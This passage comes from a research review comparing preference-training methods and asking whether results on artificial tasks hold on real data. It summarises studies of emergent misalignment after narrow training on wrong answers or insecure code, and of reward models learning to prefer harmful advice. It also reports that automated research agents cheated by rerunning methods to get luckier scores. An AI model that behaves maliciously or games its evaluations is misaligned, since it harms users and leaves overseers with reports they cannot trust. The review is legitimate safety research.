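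More accurate labels didn't reliably lead to more correct answers. The model reached 29.2% with labels chosen by GPT-4o, only about 65% of which agreed with the actual path lengths, and 18.2% with labels taken directly from the path lengths. The GPT-4o set contained only the pairs that GPT-4o scored furthest apart, which may have helped, and there were only about 62 test questions. Still, the model may have learned something that accompanies better answers, such as a complete and readable layout. Training on the same pairs with random labels would show how much of the improvement depends on which answer is labeled as better.

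### Wrong answers and harmful behavior

*Emergent misalignment* is broad harmful behavior that appears after training on a narrow task. Betley and colleagues first reported it in 2025, after training GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Later work found that training on ordinary factual errors can have a similar effect, so any task that rewards wrong answers could carry this risk.

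The strongest evidence comes from the wrong-answer experiments of Villegas-Suarez and colleagues, in which the more wrong the training answers were, the more often models gave misaligned answers. In each of four domains (mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports), the correlation between the original model's disbelief in the training answers and the rate of misaligned answers after training was above 0.8 on one set of test questions and above 0.7 on another. General ability changed little, so a standard ability test would not have revealed the problem.

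They suggest that the cause is a conflict between what the model states and what it still represents as true. In the first experiment, the effect of this conflict is hard to separate from the effect of wrong answers in general, because the answers the model found least believable were also the most absurd. Their experiment with single false facts gives better evidence. For each of 12 facts, they used the truthfulness probe to measure how strongly the trained model still favored the true version. Every model now asserted the false version, but the more strongly a model still favored the true one, the more misaligned its answers tended to be, with a correlation of 0.96 on one test and 0.77 on the other.

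They also taught each false fact in two ways. One dataset came from a model instructed to assert the fact and never admit it was false. The other came from a model given a detailed story in which the fact was true. The story version led to less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, and the probe showed that it had usually made the model believe the false fact. This fits their explanation, but a simple classifier could also tell the two datasets apart by their vocabulary, and a model ordered to lie may leave traces in its writing that are unrelated to belief.

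Wang and colleagues had raised a related concern about supervised experiments. If a model is instructed to write wrong answers for the training data, fine-tuning on them may pass on the attitude behind that instruction as well as the errors. Reinforcement learning avoids this because the policy writes its own answers and receives only a score. In their experiments with o3-mini, policies rewarded for inaccurate advice still became more misaligned as training went on. They repeated the training with a version of o3-mini that had not been taught to refuse harmful requests, and found substantially more misalignment. In supervised fine-tuning of GPT-4o, starting from a model without refusal training made little difference. They suspect that on-policy training depends more on how the original model behaves. If so, a comparison of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning could turn out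 differently on two models that are equally good at trivia.

In their supervised experiments, subtly wrong advice led to slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, contrary to what Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found. The grader may explain the difference, since it classed absurd or satirical replies as incoherent, and models trained on obvious errors produced more of them. Bad advice, such as telling someone never to see a doctor, could also hurt people in a way that wrong trivia, such as placing the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, does not.

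Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal activations before and after fine-tuning and found a direction associated with morally dubious characters, which they called a toxic persona. Pushing the original model's activations along this direction made it misaligned, and pushing a misaligned model's activations the other way reduced the misalignment. Training on wrong answers may therefore strengthen a character that the model already associates with giving wrong answers. This could explain why questions about chemical symbols are a poor test of the side effects of training on capital cities. A testbed with inverted preferences also needs open-ended questions, with the replies scored for harm.

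### Reward models and the politeness control

Reward models can also generalize a narrow preference. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) took a reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B and trained it on 1,000 pairs in which harmful medical advice was preferred to sound advice. They trained another copy on harmful financial advice. As a control, they used 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the politer one was preferred. A different language model wrote the test pairs, so that the reward models couldn't succeed by recognizing the style of the training pairs.

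The table shows how often each model gave the harmful answer the higher score.

| Test pairs | Before training | Politeness | Harmful medical advice | Harmful financial advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight kinds of advice | 0% | 9.5% | 87.6% | 97.6% |
| Open-ended questions | 0.5% | 0.1% | 16.9% | 36.9% |

Another table in the paper gives the financial figure as 95.5%, which doesn't change the conclusion. The preference for harmful advice spread to every other kind of advice tested, including career, legal and sports, and more weakly to the open-ended questions.

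The politeness control shows that part of the change didn't depend on harmful content. On medical pairs, the control model preferred the harmful answer 22.2% of the time, and its average reward gap between sound and harmful advice shrank from 37.1 to 3.0. Without this control, Puri and Prakash might have attributed the whole loss of separation to the harmful labels. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the original model already preferred the politer answer in 40% of pairs. Learning politeness therefore took a much smaller change than reversing the preference for sound advice, which the original model showed in every pair.

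These results suggest that in RLHF on an inverted task, a reward model trained to prefer wrong capital cities might also give higher scores to wrong or harmful answers on other subjects. A policy trained on prompts outside the target questions would then learn from those scores. An answer key doesn't generalize this way, so the experimenter should keep policies trained on a learned reward separate from those trained directly on the key.

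Puri and Prakash also trained the underlying language models on the same data. For each test pair, they checked whether the model gave the harmful answer a higher average log-probability per token.

| Model and training data | Before | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, financial | 24.8% | 56.1% | 71.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medical | 24.8% | 54.2% | 66.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, financial | 22.5% | 47.4% | 30.9% |
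| Qwen3-8B, medical | 22.5% | 46.3% | 30.0% |

DPO moved Llama further than supervised fine-tuning did, but the opposite was true for Qwen. Comparing the methods on only one of these models would have led to a misleading general conclusion.

When the models wrote their own answers to open-ended questions, however, supervised fine-tuning produced misaligned answers 1.2% to 8% of the time, while none of DPO's 800 answers were misaligned. DPO might be better at limiting spread, or it might have changed how the model ranks existing answers without much changing what it writes, as often happens when DPO's loss falls before an answer reverses. To decide between these explanations, one would have to ask the DPO models for medical or financial advice and count the harmful replies. If that advice were sound, the lack of misaligned answers to the open-ended questions would be weak evidence that DPO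 limits spread.

### The case that overtraining is to blame

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, argue that emergent misalignment is uncommon and mostly avoidable. They trained GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code, to control for drift that any training on code might cause. They then had the models complete 240 neutral sentence openings, such as one about being betrayed, and used a language model to rate the completions.

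GPT-4o became misaligned, as in the original study. Of the 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned with both random seeds, and both have more than 200 billion parameters. Three others became misaligned with only one seed.

Misalignment also appeared after the models had learned most of the insecure-coding task. For each affected run, Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the last checkpoint that was not significantly more misaligned than the copy trained on secure code. By then, the models had learned an average of 93% of the task. In one DeepSeek run, this checkpoint came at step 8 of 40. They could not save checkpoints for GPT-4o, but cutting its learning rate to 3% of the usual value removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

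The lack of a significant difference doesn't establish that a checkpoint was safe, which would take an equivalence test.

The finding about size also doesn't seem to extend to wrong answers. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found misaligned answers more than 60% of the time in a model with 27 billion parameters. Schreiber and Goldstein cite research by Chua and colleagues in which Qwen3-32B showed no emergent misalignment after training on insecure code but a rate of about 42% after training on medical data. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained models on medical data, early stopping avoided emergent misalignment in 67% of cases. The subject of the training data matters, and insecure code may be one of the milder subjects for small models.

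Late onset still matters when comparing methods, because some keep changing the policy after it has learned to give the wrong answers. GRPO stops learning from a question once every sampled answer is wrong, while DPO keeps widening the margin and supervised fine-tuning keeps raising the wrong answer's probability. After the same number of steps, some policies may therefore have trained far beyond the point of success, and others much less so. It is fairer to measure harmful answers when each method first reverses the answers to, say, 90% of the target questions, and again later in training.

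### A harmless preference beside the inverted one

The evidence on misalignment shows that an inverted preference can itself affect a model's other behavior. If a model trained on one gives harmful replies, the experimenter can't tell whether the training method would cause them with any unusual preference or only when it teaches falsehoods.

Testing a harmless, arbitrary preference alongside the inverted one would help. For example, the experimenter could reward correct answers written in capital letters, so that "PARIS" is preferred to "Paris". A program can check for capitals, and most models would rarely write that way unprompted. The target and retained questions can be the same as in the inverted task.

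The reference model should show the two preferred behaviors at rates as close as possible. If it writes in capitals 1% of the time and answers wrongly 1% of the time, the same β sets the same target for both preferences, and GRPO's first samples are equally likely to include a rewarded answer. Without this match, as in the politeness control, the harmless preference might appear safer only because it required less training.

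Comparing the two tasks can then distinguish different kinds of spread. If capitals appear in the answers about chemical symbols, the method has trouble confining any change to the target questions. If errors spread beyond the target questions but capitals don't, the problem is more specific to wrong answers. The difference between the two tasks in harmful replies to open-ended questions estimates how much of the misalignment comes from rewarding falsehoods.

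One arbitrary preference may not be enough, so the experimenter should try two or three harmless ones and check those policies for harmful replies too. Puri and Prakash describe a 2026 study by Jørgenvåg and colleagues in which reinforcement learning produced emergent misalignment even with apparently harmless rewards. After a short warm-up had taught the model to produce some rewarded answers, GRPO with a language-model grader caused more misalignment than supervised fine-tuning on the same number of samples.

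### Keeping the change while limiting its spread

Some researchers have looked for ways to teach the narrow task without the broader damage. This may be difficult because a broader solution is easier for the model to learn. Puri and Prakash summarize work by Soligo and colleagues, who found that a model can learn a narrow solution under a KL penalty. But a broad solution achieves a lower loss for the same size of weight change and is more robust to disturbances, so training without the penalty tends to find it.

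DPO and most forms of RLHF keep the model somewhat close to the reference model, while plain supervised fine-tuning does not. This could help them limit spread, but it also slows the intended reversal. A comparison should include supervised fine-tuning with a KL penalty to separate the benefit of the penalty from the benefit of preference labels.

Researchers have tested other approaches mostly with supervised fine-tuning. *Inoculation prompting* adds an instruction asking for the unwanted behavior to the training prompts, so that the model associates the behavior with the instruction. *Concept ablation fine-tuning* identifies internal features linked to the unwanted behavior and blocks their influence during training. Schreiber and Goldstein report earlier results for both, shown here with their own results and those of Wang and colleagues.

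| Approach | Reported effect | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | No significant misalignment, with 93% of the task learned on average | Small changes may go undetected |
| Lower learning rate | 76.5% less misalignment in GPT-4o | About a quarter of it remains |
| Inoculation prompting | Misalignment fell from about 20% to 3% in GPT-4.1-mini | Suitable prompts can bring it back |
| Concept ablation fine-tuning | About ten times less misalignment in two models | Someone must interpret features for each model |
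| Later training on good examples | 200 examples suppressed misalignment from insecure code | May also undo the intended change |

These figures can't be used to rank the approaches, because they come from different models, data and tests. The last approach needs particular care on an inverted trivia task. If the good examples include correct answers about capital cities, they will undo the change the experimenter wanted to keep. Examples from an unrelated subject would be safer, and the experimenter should test the model on the target questions again afterward.

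A low rate of harmful replies can also be misleading, because the model may still misbehave on other prompts. Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculation prompting, later training on benign data and mixing in harmless data can all leave misalignment in place on prompts that resemble the training data. Schreiber and Goldstein found a similar problem with early stopping in one of their two consistently affected models. Under prompts designed to provoke bad behavior, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained version, while the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 was no worse than its copy trained on secure code. Tests for a trivia task should therefore include open-ended questions that mention capital cities or use the same conversational frames as the training questions.

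## Do rankings from artificial tasks hold on real preference data?

Rankings from artificial tasks sometimes hold on real preference data, but few researchers have checked. In the most direct test, from 2023, methods ranked in nearly the same order under simulated and human labels, but it covered only a handful of methods and one small model. Most other studies that move from artificial to realistic tasks follow a single idea, so they can show that its effect persists but not that it would still outperform the alternatives.

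Researchers use artificial tasks to support claims of different strength. A single controlled experiment can show that a mechanism exists, for example that DPO can make both answers in a pair less likely, if a control run rules out other causes. Showing that one method beats another on a given task also requires comparable tuning and several training runs per method. To claim that the methods rank in the same order on another task, researchers have to run them on both tasks and compare the rankings. Even then, short rankings often agree by chance. If the two rankings were unrelated, two methods would still finish in the same order half the time, three methods one time in six, and four methods one time in 24.

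### Simulated and human labels in 2023

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built simulated annotators so that researchers could develop methods without paying people for labels. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 10,000 examples, sampled pairs of answers to another 10,000 instructions, and collected labels from crowdworkers and the simulator. The simulator combined 13 annotators, made from several language models and prompts, and flipped a quarter of its labels at random.

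They then trained methods on each set of labels. Human judges scored the policies trained on human labels, and simulated judges scored the others. The table gives win rates against Davinci003, an OpenAI model of the time.

| System | Simulated labels and judges | Human labels and judges |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best of 1,024 samples | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration (fine-tuning on the best samples) | 41.9% | 45.7% |
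| Supervised fine-tuning, 52,000 examples | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 10,000 examples | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Further fine-tuning on preferred answers | 36.6% | 37.9% |

The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.94 for these six systems. The paper's main reported correlation, 0.98, also covers four models that the researchers did not train, such as GPT-4 and the original LLaMA. For those models, only the judge differed between the two conditions.

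Only four of the six systems use preference labels, and these four ranked in the same order in the simulation and on real preference data. The order was uncertain even within the simulation, because PPO led best-of-1,024 by 1.8 points and each win rate had a standard error of about 1.8 points. Simulated and human judges also both preferred longer answers, which may have helped the rankings agree. Choosing the best of 16 samples raised the average length from 278 to 570 characters.

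DPO tied with PPO in the simulation, but Dubois and colleagues never trained it on human labels. They also left out two methods that had done badly in development, so the study doesn't test whether a method that fails in simulation might succeed with people. One was Quark, which trains on the highest-reward samples. Its samples' rewards rose during training, but it won only 35.6% of comparisons, slightly less than the model it started from. Dubois and colleagues note that methods validated on simpler tasks fell short in their setting.

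Training on more consistent labels produced a ranking that matched the human results less well. A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with the majority of human annotators 65% of the time, about as often as another person did. But a new GPT-4 label differed from the majority of three others only 10% of the time, compared with 35% for people and 43% for the noisy simulator. When the researchers trained on GPT-4's labels, over-optimization disappeared and best-of-1,024 appeared much better than PPO, contrary to the human results.

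An answer key is even more consistent, so a task labeled with one could mislead in the same way about methods that learn a reward model. Repeating the comparison with a quarter of the labels flipped would be an easy check. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, flipping 30% of the labels dropped iterative DPO from first place to second.

A simulator that ranks methods well may still be bad for training the final model. In comparisons judged by people, PPO trained on the noisy simulated labels won 43%, compared with 44% for the starting model and 50% for PPO trained on GPT-4's labels.

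### From bold headings to a full training recipe

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) proposed that a model can improve by learning to prefer a weak answer to an even weaker one, because the difference between the two shows which way to improve. They started with a toy task and worked up to a complete training recipe.

In the toy task, an answer is better if it contains more bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 headings per reply before training, and most of the training answers contained fewer.

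| Training | Headings in the training answers | Headings per reply afterward |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3 | 4.4 |
| DPO | 3 preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, reversed | 2 preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, no difference | 3 preferred to 3 | 6.1 |

The two controls show that the direction of the preference caused the increase. The model had begun to turn almost every word into a heading, and this scores as success on the task even though nobody would want it.

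For the second stage, Geng and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of the 3B model. The 8B model's average score over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Training on reversed pairs instead lowered it to 63.2, and supervised fine-tuning on its own answers lowered it to 62.7. As in the toy task, using DPO to prefer the better answers gave the best result, but the gain was only 0.4 points, which a different random seed could easily erase.

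The third stage used Tülu 3, an openly published recipe for training models with 8 billion or more parameters. The original recipe collects answers from 22 models, many of them much larger than the one in training, and uses GPT-4o to choose between them. Geng and colleagues replaced this data with pairs in which an answer from Qwen 2.5 3B was always preferred to one from the 1.5B version. Training on these pairs raised the average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, while the original data raised it to 63.0. The result was similar when they started from a different model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT.

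The mechanism therefore held in a very different setting, and so did one ranking. DPO beat supervised fine-tuning at all three stages when the preferred answers were no better than the model's own. Geng and colleagues also report that DPO with answers from the 3B model produced larger gains than supervised fine-tuning on answers from a 72B model. This result is less certain, because they picked the better of two DPO datasets for the 3B model but had only one supervised dataset for the 72B model. The starting model had also been fine-tuned on answers from strong sources, so more supervised training may have had less to add.

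Results on the toy task did not predict that training on two of 21 datasets built from pairs of Qwen models would make the model worse. In both datasets, the preferred answers came from the 72B model and the rejected ones from the 32B or 14B model. The probabilities of both the preferred and rejected answers fell during training, as in the likelihood displacement that Razin and colleagues produced with one-token answers. Geng and colleagues suspect that this drop is especially harmful when both answers are much better than the model's own.

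### Does choosing the pairs carefully beat choosing at random?

Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, studied how to spend a limited labeling budget. They proved that, with enough labels, DPO's shortfall from the best achievable policy is at most

(C/n) × trace(I × Σ⁺),

where n is the number of labels and C is a constant. The matrix I describes how strongly each direction of change in the model's parameters affects the policy. Σ describes how much the chosen pairs reveal about each direction, and Σ⁺ is its inverse (strictly, a pseudoinverse). The bound is large when the pairs reveal little about a direction that matters. The best choice of pairs depends on the optimal policy, which nobody knows beforehand, so Han and colleagues use the reference model in its place.

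In exact simulations with Bradley-Terry labels, this approximation did almost as well as a design that used the true optimum. It clearly beat both choosing pairs uniformly and choosing answers in proportion to their probability under the reference model.

They next used the film-review task of Rafailov and colleagues, again with GPT-2-large but with only 175 comparisons. In one test they selected 175 prompts from 1,000, and in another they selected one pair from eight answers to each of 175 prompts. Both times, policies trained on the designed selection earned more reward at a given KL divergence than those trained on arbitrary pairs. Finally, they trained Pythia-2.8B on either half or 60% of 160,800 pairs from Anthropic's assistant dialogues, and used GPT-4.1 to compare each policy's answers with the preferred answers in the dataset. The designed selection led to higher win rates than arbitrary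 pairs at all three sampling temperatures.

The advantage over an unplanned choice carried over to the later experiments, but these tested only part of the simulated ranking because they included a single competing method. For the film reviews, that method, which closely resembles the weakest one in the simulations, took two arbitrary samples from the reference model. The results might have been closer with a stronger competing method.

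Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tested another selection rule on more recent models, using online DPO. Their rule picks the prompts for which the policy's answers are least predictable, then the pairs with the largest difference in DPO's implied reward. The models were Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and the data covered harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions.

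The selection rule gave no consistent improvement over random pairs, though it did help Gemma-2B on the harmlessness data, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long. With a safety reward model as judge, Gemma's accuracy on general benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 points with random pairs, because some runs collapsed, but barely changed with the selection rule. With the weakest judge, some policies won more than 90% of comparisons while losing over ten points on the benchmarks, a drop that could not have been detected from win rates alone.

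These results don't contradict those of Han and colleagues, who chose all their pairs before collecting any labels and used a different rule. A large implied reward difference also means that the policy already strongly favors one response, so the label may add little information. Still, a refinement that works on GPT-2-large and Pythia needs retesting on recent models before anyone relies on it there. Comparing Han and colleagues' design with random pair selection on Qwen2.5-7B, using several seeds, would be a good start.

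### Held-out tests by automated researchers

Automated agents can test far more methods than people. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports on agents built with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes, and received a score. Each search addressed one of ten failures, such as sycophancy, deception or following instructions hidden in a document (prompt injection).

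The score was the geometric mean of a method's progress on three to five benchmarks, so a method that made no progress on one of them scored zero overall. Progress on a benchmark was the fraction of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closed.

For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. Chen and colleagues then chose the leading method that did best on this benchmark and applied it to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, where it still helped. It also reduced the failure in almost all tests with Petri, an auditing tool in which another model tries to provoke bad behavior in conversation.

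All of these comparisons are with an untrained model, so they show that good methods keep working but not that the best method remains the best. For two failures, Chen and colleagues also audited methods from different parts of the leaderboard. Petri scores run from 1 to 10, and lower scores are safer.

| Position on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
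| 1st percentile | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The leaderboard separated poor methods from decent ones, but ranking first brought little or no benefit over ranking in the middle. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that four methods per failure are too few to show whether the gains level off. If the pattern holds more widely, artificial tasks may be more useful for eliminating bad methods than for choosing between good ones.

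Using a single benchmark gave much worse results. In one search scored only on a prompt-injection benchmark, the winner closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. Of two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened the gap by 11.9% on the other. Three searches, each scored on one jailbreak benchmark, also produced winners with almost no average benefit on the others. These benchmarks all measured roughly the same failure, so a method chosen on capital cities alone could easily be just as specialized.

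Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a far larger model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had raised the checkpoint's alignment score to 65%, close to the released model's 72%. But Sonnet 5 could change only the training data, so this experiment can't show whether a ranking of training methods holds at that scale.

### Reasons an order might change

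Most of these rankings come from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the order can change even between small models. For example, DPO spread a preference for harmful advice further than supervised fine-tuning did in Llama, but less far in Qwen. A ranking from one small model is therefore weak evidence of how the methods would rank in a much larger one.

Oh and colleagues trained only LoRA adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a frozen model. This may limit how far a model drifts, so a method that looks harmless with an adapter could do more damage when training updates every weight.

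Short answers can also make methods look more alike than they are. The first steps of DPO and supervised fine-tuning closely match on one-token answers, but may not on paragraph-length ones.

An answer key is based on one clear preference, but people want several things at once. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* compared methods on five qualities using LLaMA-7B and found that none was best on all five. DPO's long replies helped it offer useful alternatives when refusing harmful requests but made it less concise. The ranking of methods also changed between test sets for the same quality. The table shows how often each policy complied with harmful requests.

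| Method | Same source as the training data | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.5% | 11.0% | 2.4% |
| KTO | 4.0% | 28.6% | 34.3% |
| PPO | 5.2% | 17.9% | 2.0% |
| ORPO | 8.5% | 41.6% | 45.8% |

KTO did slightly better than PPO on requests like those in training, but on DataAdvisor it complied 17 times as often as PPO. The methods used different settings, including learning rates that differed by a factor of ten, so the table doesn't show which method is safest. But the different settings can't explain why the order changes between columns, because each row describes a single trained policy.

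Tuning matters more when someone applies a ranking to a new task. A method that led on an artificial task only because its settings suited that task may lose its lead elsewhere, just as many reported leads disappeared when Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned the methods with a common search.

### When is failure on a clean task informative?

One argument for artificial tasks is that a method's failure on a clean task reveals a fault worth knowing about, because with a correct answer key the failure can't come from noisy labels or a biased judge. For example, likelihood displacement first appeared with one-word answers, and a similar fall in probability occurred with the two failed datasets in the Tülu experiments.

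This reply is less convincing when a method fails because the rewarded answers are too rare. GRPO, for example, gets almost no useful groups from questions that the model gets wrong once in 1,000 attempts. This problem rarely arises on ordinary chat data, because a learned reward model gives different answers different scores. Chen and colleagues excluded any benchmark on which the untrained model scored below 5%, since the model might have lacked the necessary ability. A model that knows the right answer is able to give a wrong one, but its starting score on a screened inverted task would still fall below 5%.

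An experimenter can separate the two kinds of failure by varying the starting model. Brief supervised fine-tuning could produce models that answer the target questions wrongly 1%, 10% and 50% of the time. Every method would then train from each model, with β recalculated to keep the target the same. If GRPO falls behind only from the 1% model, its weakness is in finding rare answers. That matters much more for teaching a model something it almost never does than for refining behavior it already shows. A method that still fails from the 50% model has a more general problem. The fine-tuning may cause side effects, so the experimenter should measure them before the comparison begins.

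Success on a clean task is harder to interpret, because the task may lack the conditions that would make the method fail. For example, Geng and colleagues' heading task had no answers far better than those the model could write.

### What a fair comparison should report

A comparison should first report how many settings the experimenter tried for each method, because a larger search produces a higher best score even when all the settings are equally good. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of six runs will be about 2.5 points above average and the best of 24 about 3.9, so the more heavily tuned method gains an undeserved lead of 1.4 points. Rerunning the chosen settings with new seeds removes this advantage. Chen and colleagues' agents learned to exploit such luck. In 26 of 39 confirmed attempts at cheating, they reran the same method in the hope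 of a higher score.

Chen and colleagues also compared types of training on sycophancy, and unusually evenly, with at least 150 attempts for each. Supervised fine-tuning closed at most 6.0% of the gap. Adding a KL term, which trained the policy to match the output probabilities of another copy of the model, raised this to 18.7%, and unrestricted searches reached 26.4%. They ran each search only once, on a model with 2 billion parameters, but the difference is too large to be explained by neglected tuning.

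A report should give β for every method that uses it, along with the measured KL divergence on target and retained questions. Only the divergence covers all the methods, because supervised fine-tuning has no β and ORPO's β has a different meaning.

The report should also include the numbers of labels and generated samples, because methods differ greatly in how they use them. For 500 questions, DPO needs 500 labeled pairs, which it can reuse on every pass. GRPO with groups of eight generates 4,000 new answers on each pass, each of which needs a score. Scoring them with an answer key costs almost nothing. Dubois and colleagues paid people about 30 cents per comparison. If scoring an answer cost the same, GRPO's labels would cost $1,200 per pass, compared with $150 in total for DPO. A method that wins with a free answer key may therefore be a poor choice when people supply the labels.

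Reporting the result from each seed is more useful than reporting only an average, because readers can see how often the order of the methods reverses. Four seeds per method give 16 possible pairs with one run from each method. If the first method wins nine of those pairs, the results barely support a ranking.

Finally, the experimenter should repeat the comparison on a second task of a different kind. After inverted trivia, a set of chat comparisons labeled by people, with longer answers and both answers in each pair sampled from the reference model, would be a better choice than more trivia, which would share most of the first task's peculiarities. The experimenter should search over each method's settings again, with the same number of attempts as before. The report should give the results for each task separately, because an average would hide any change in the methods' order.
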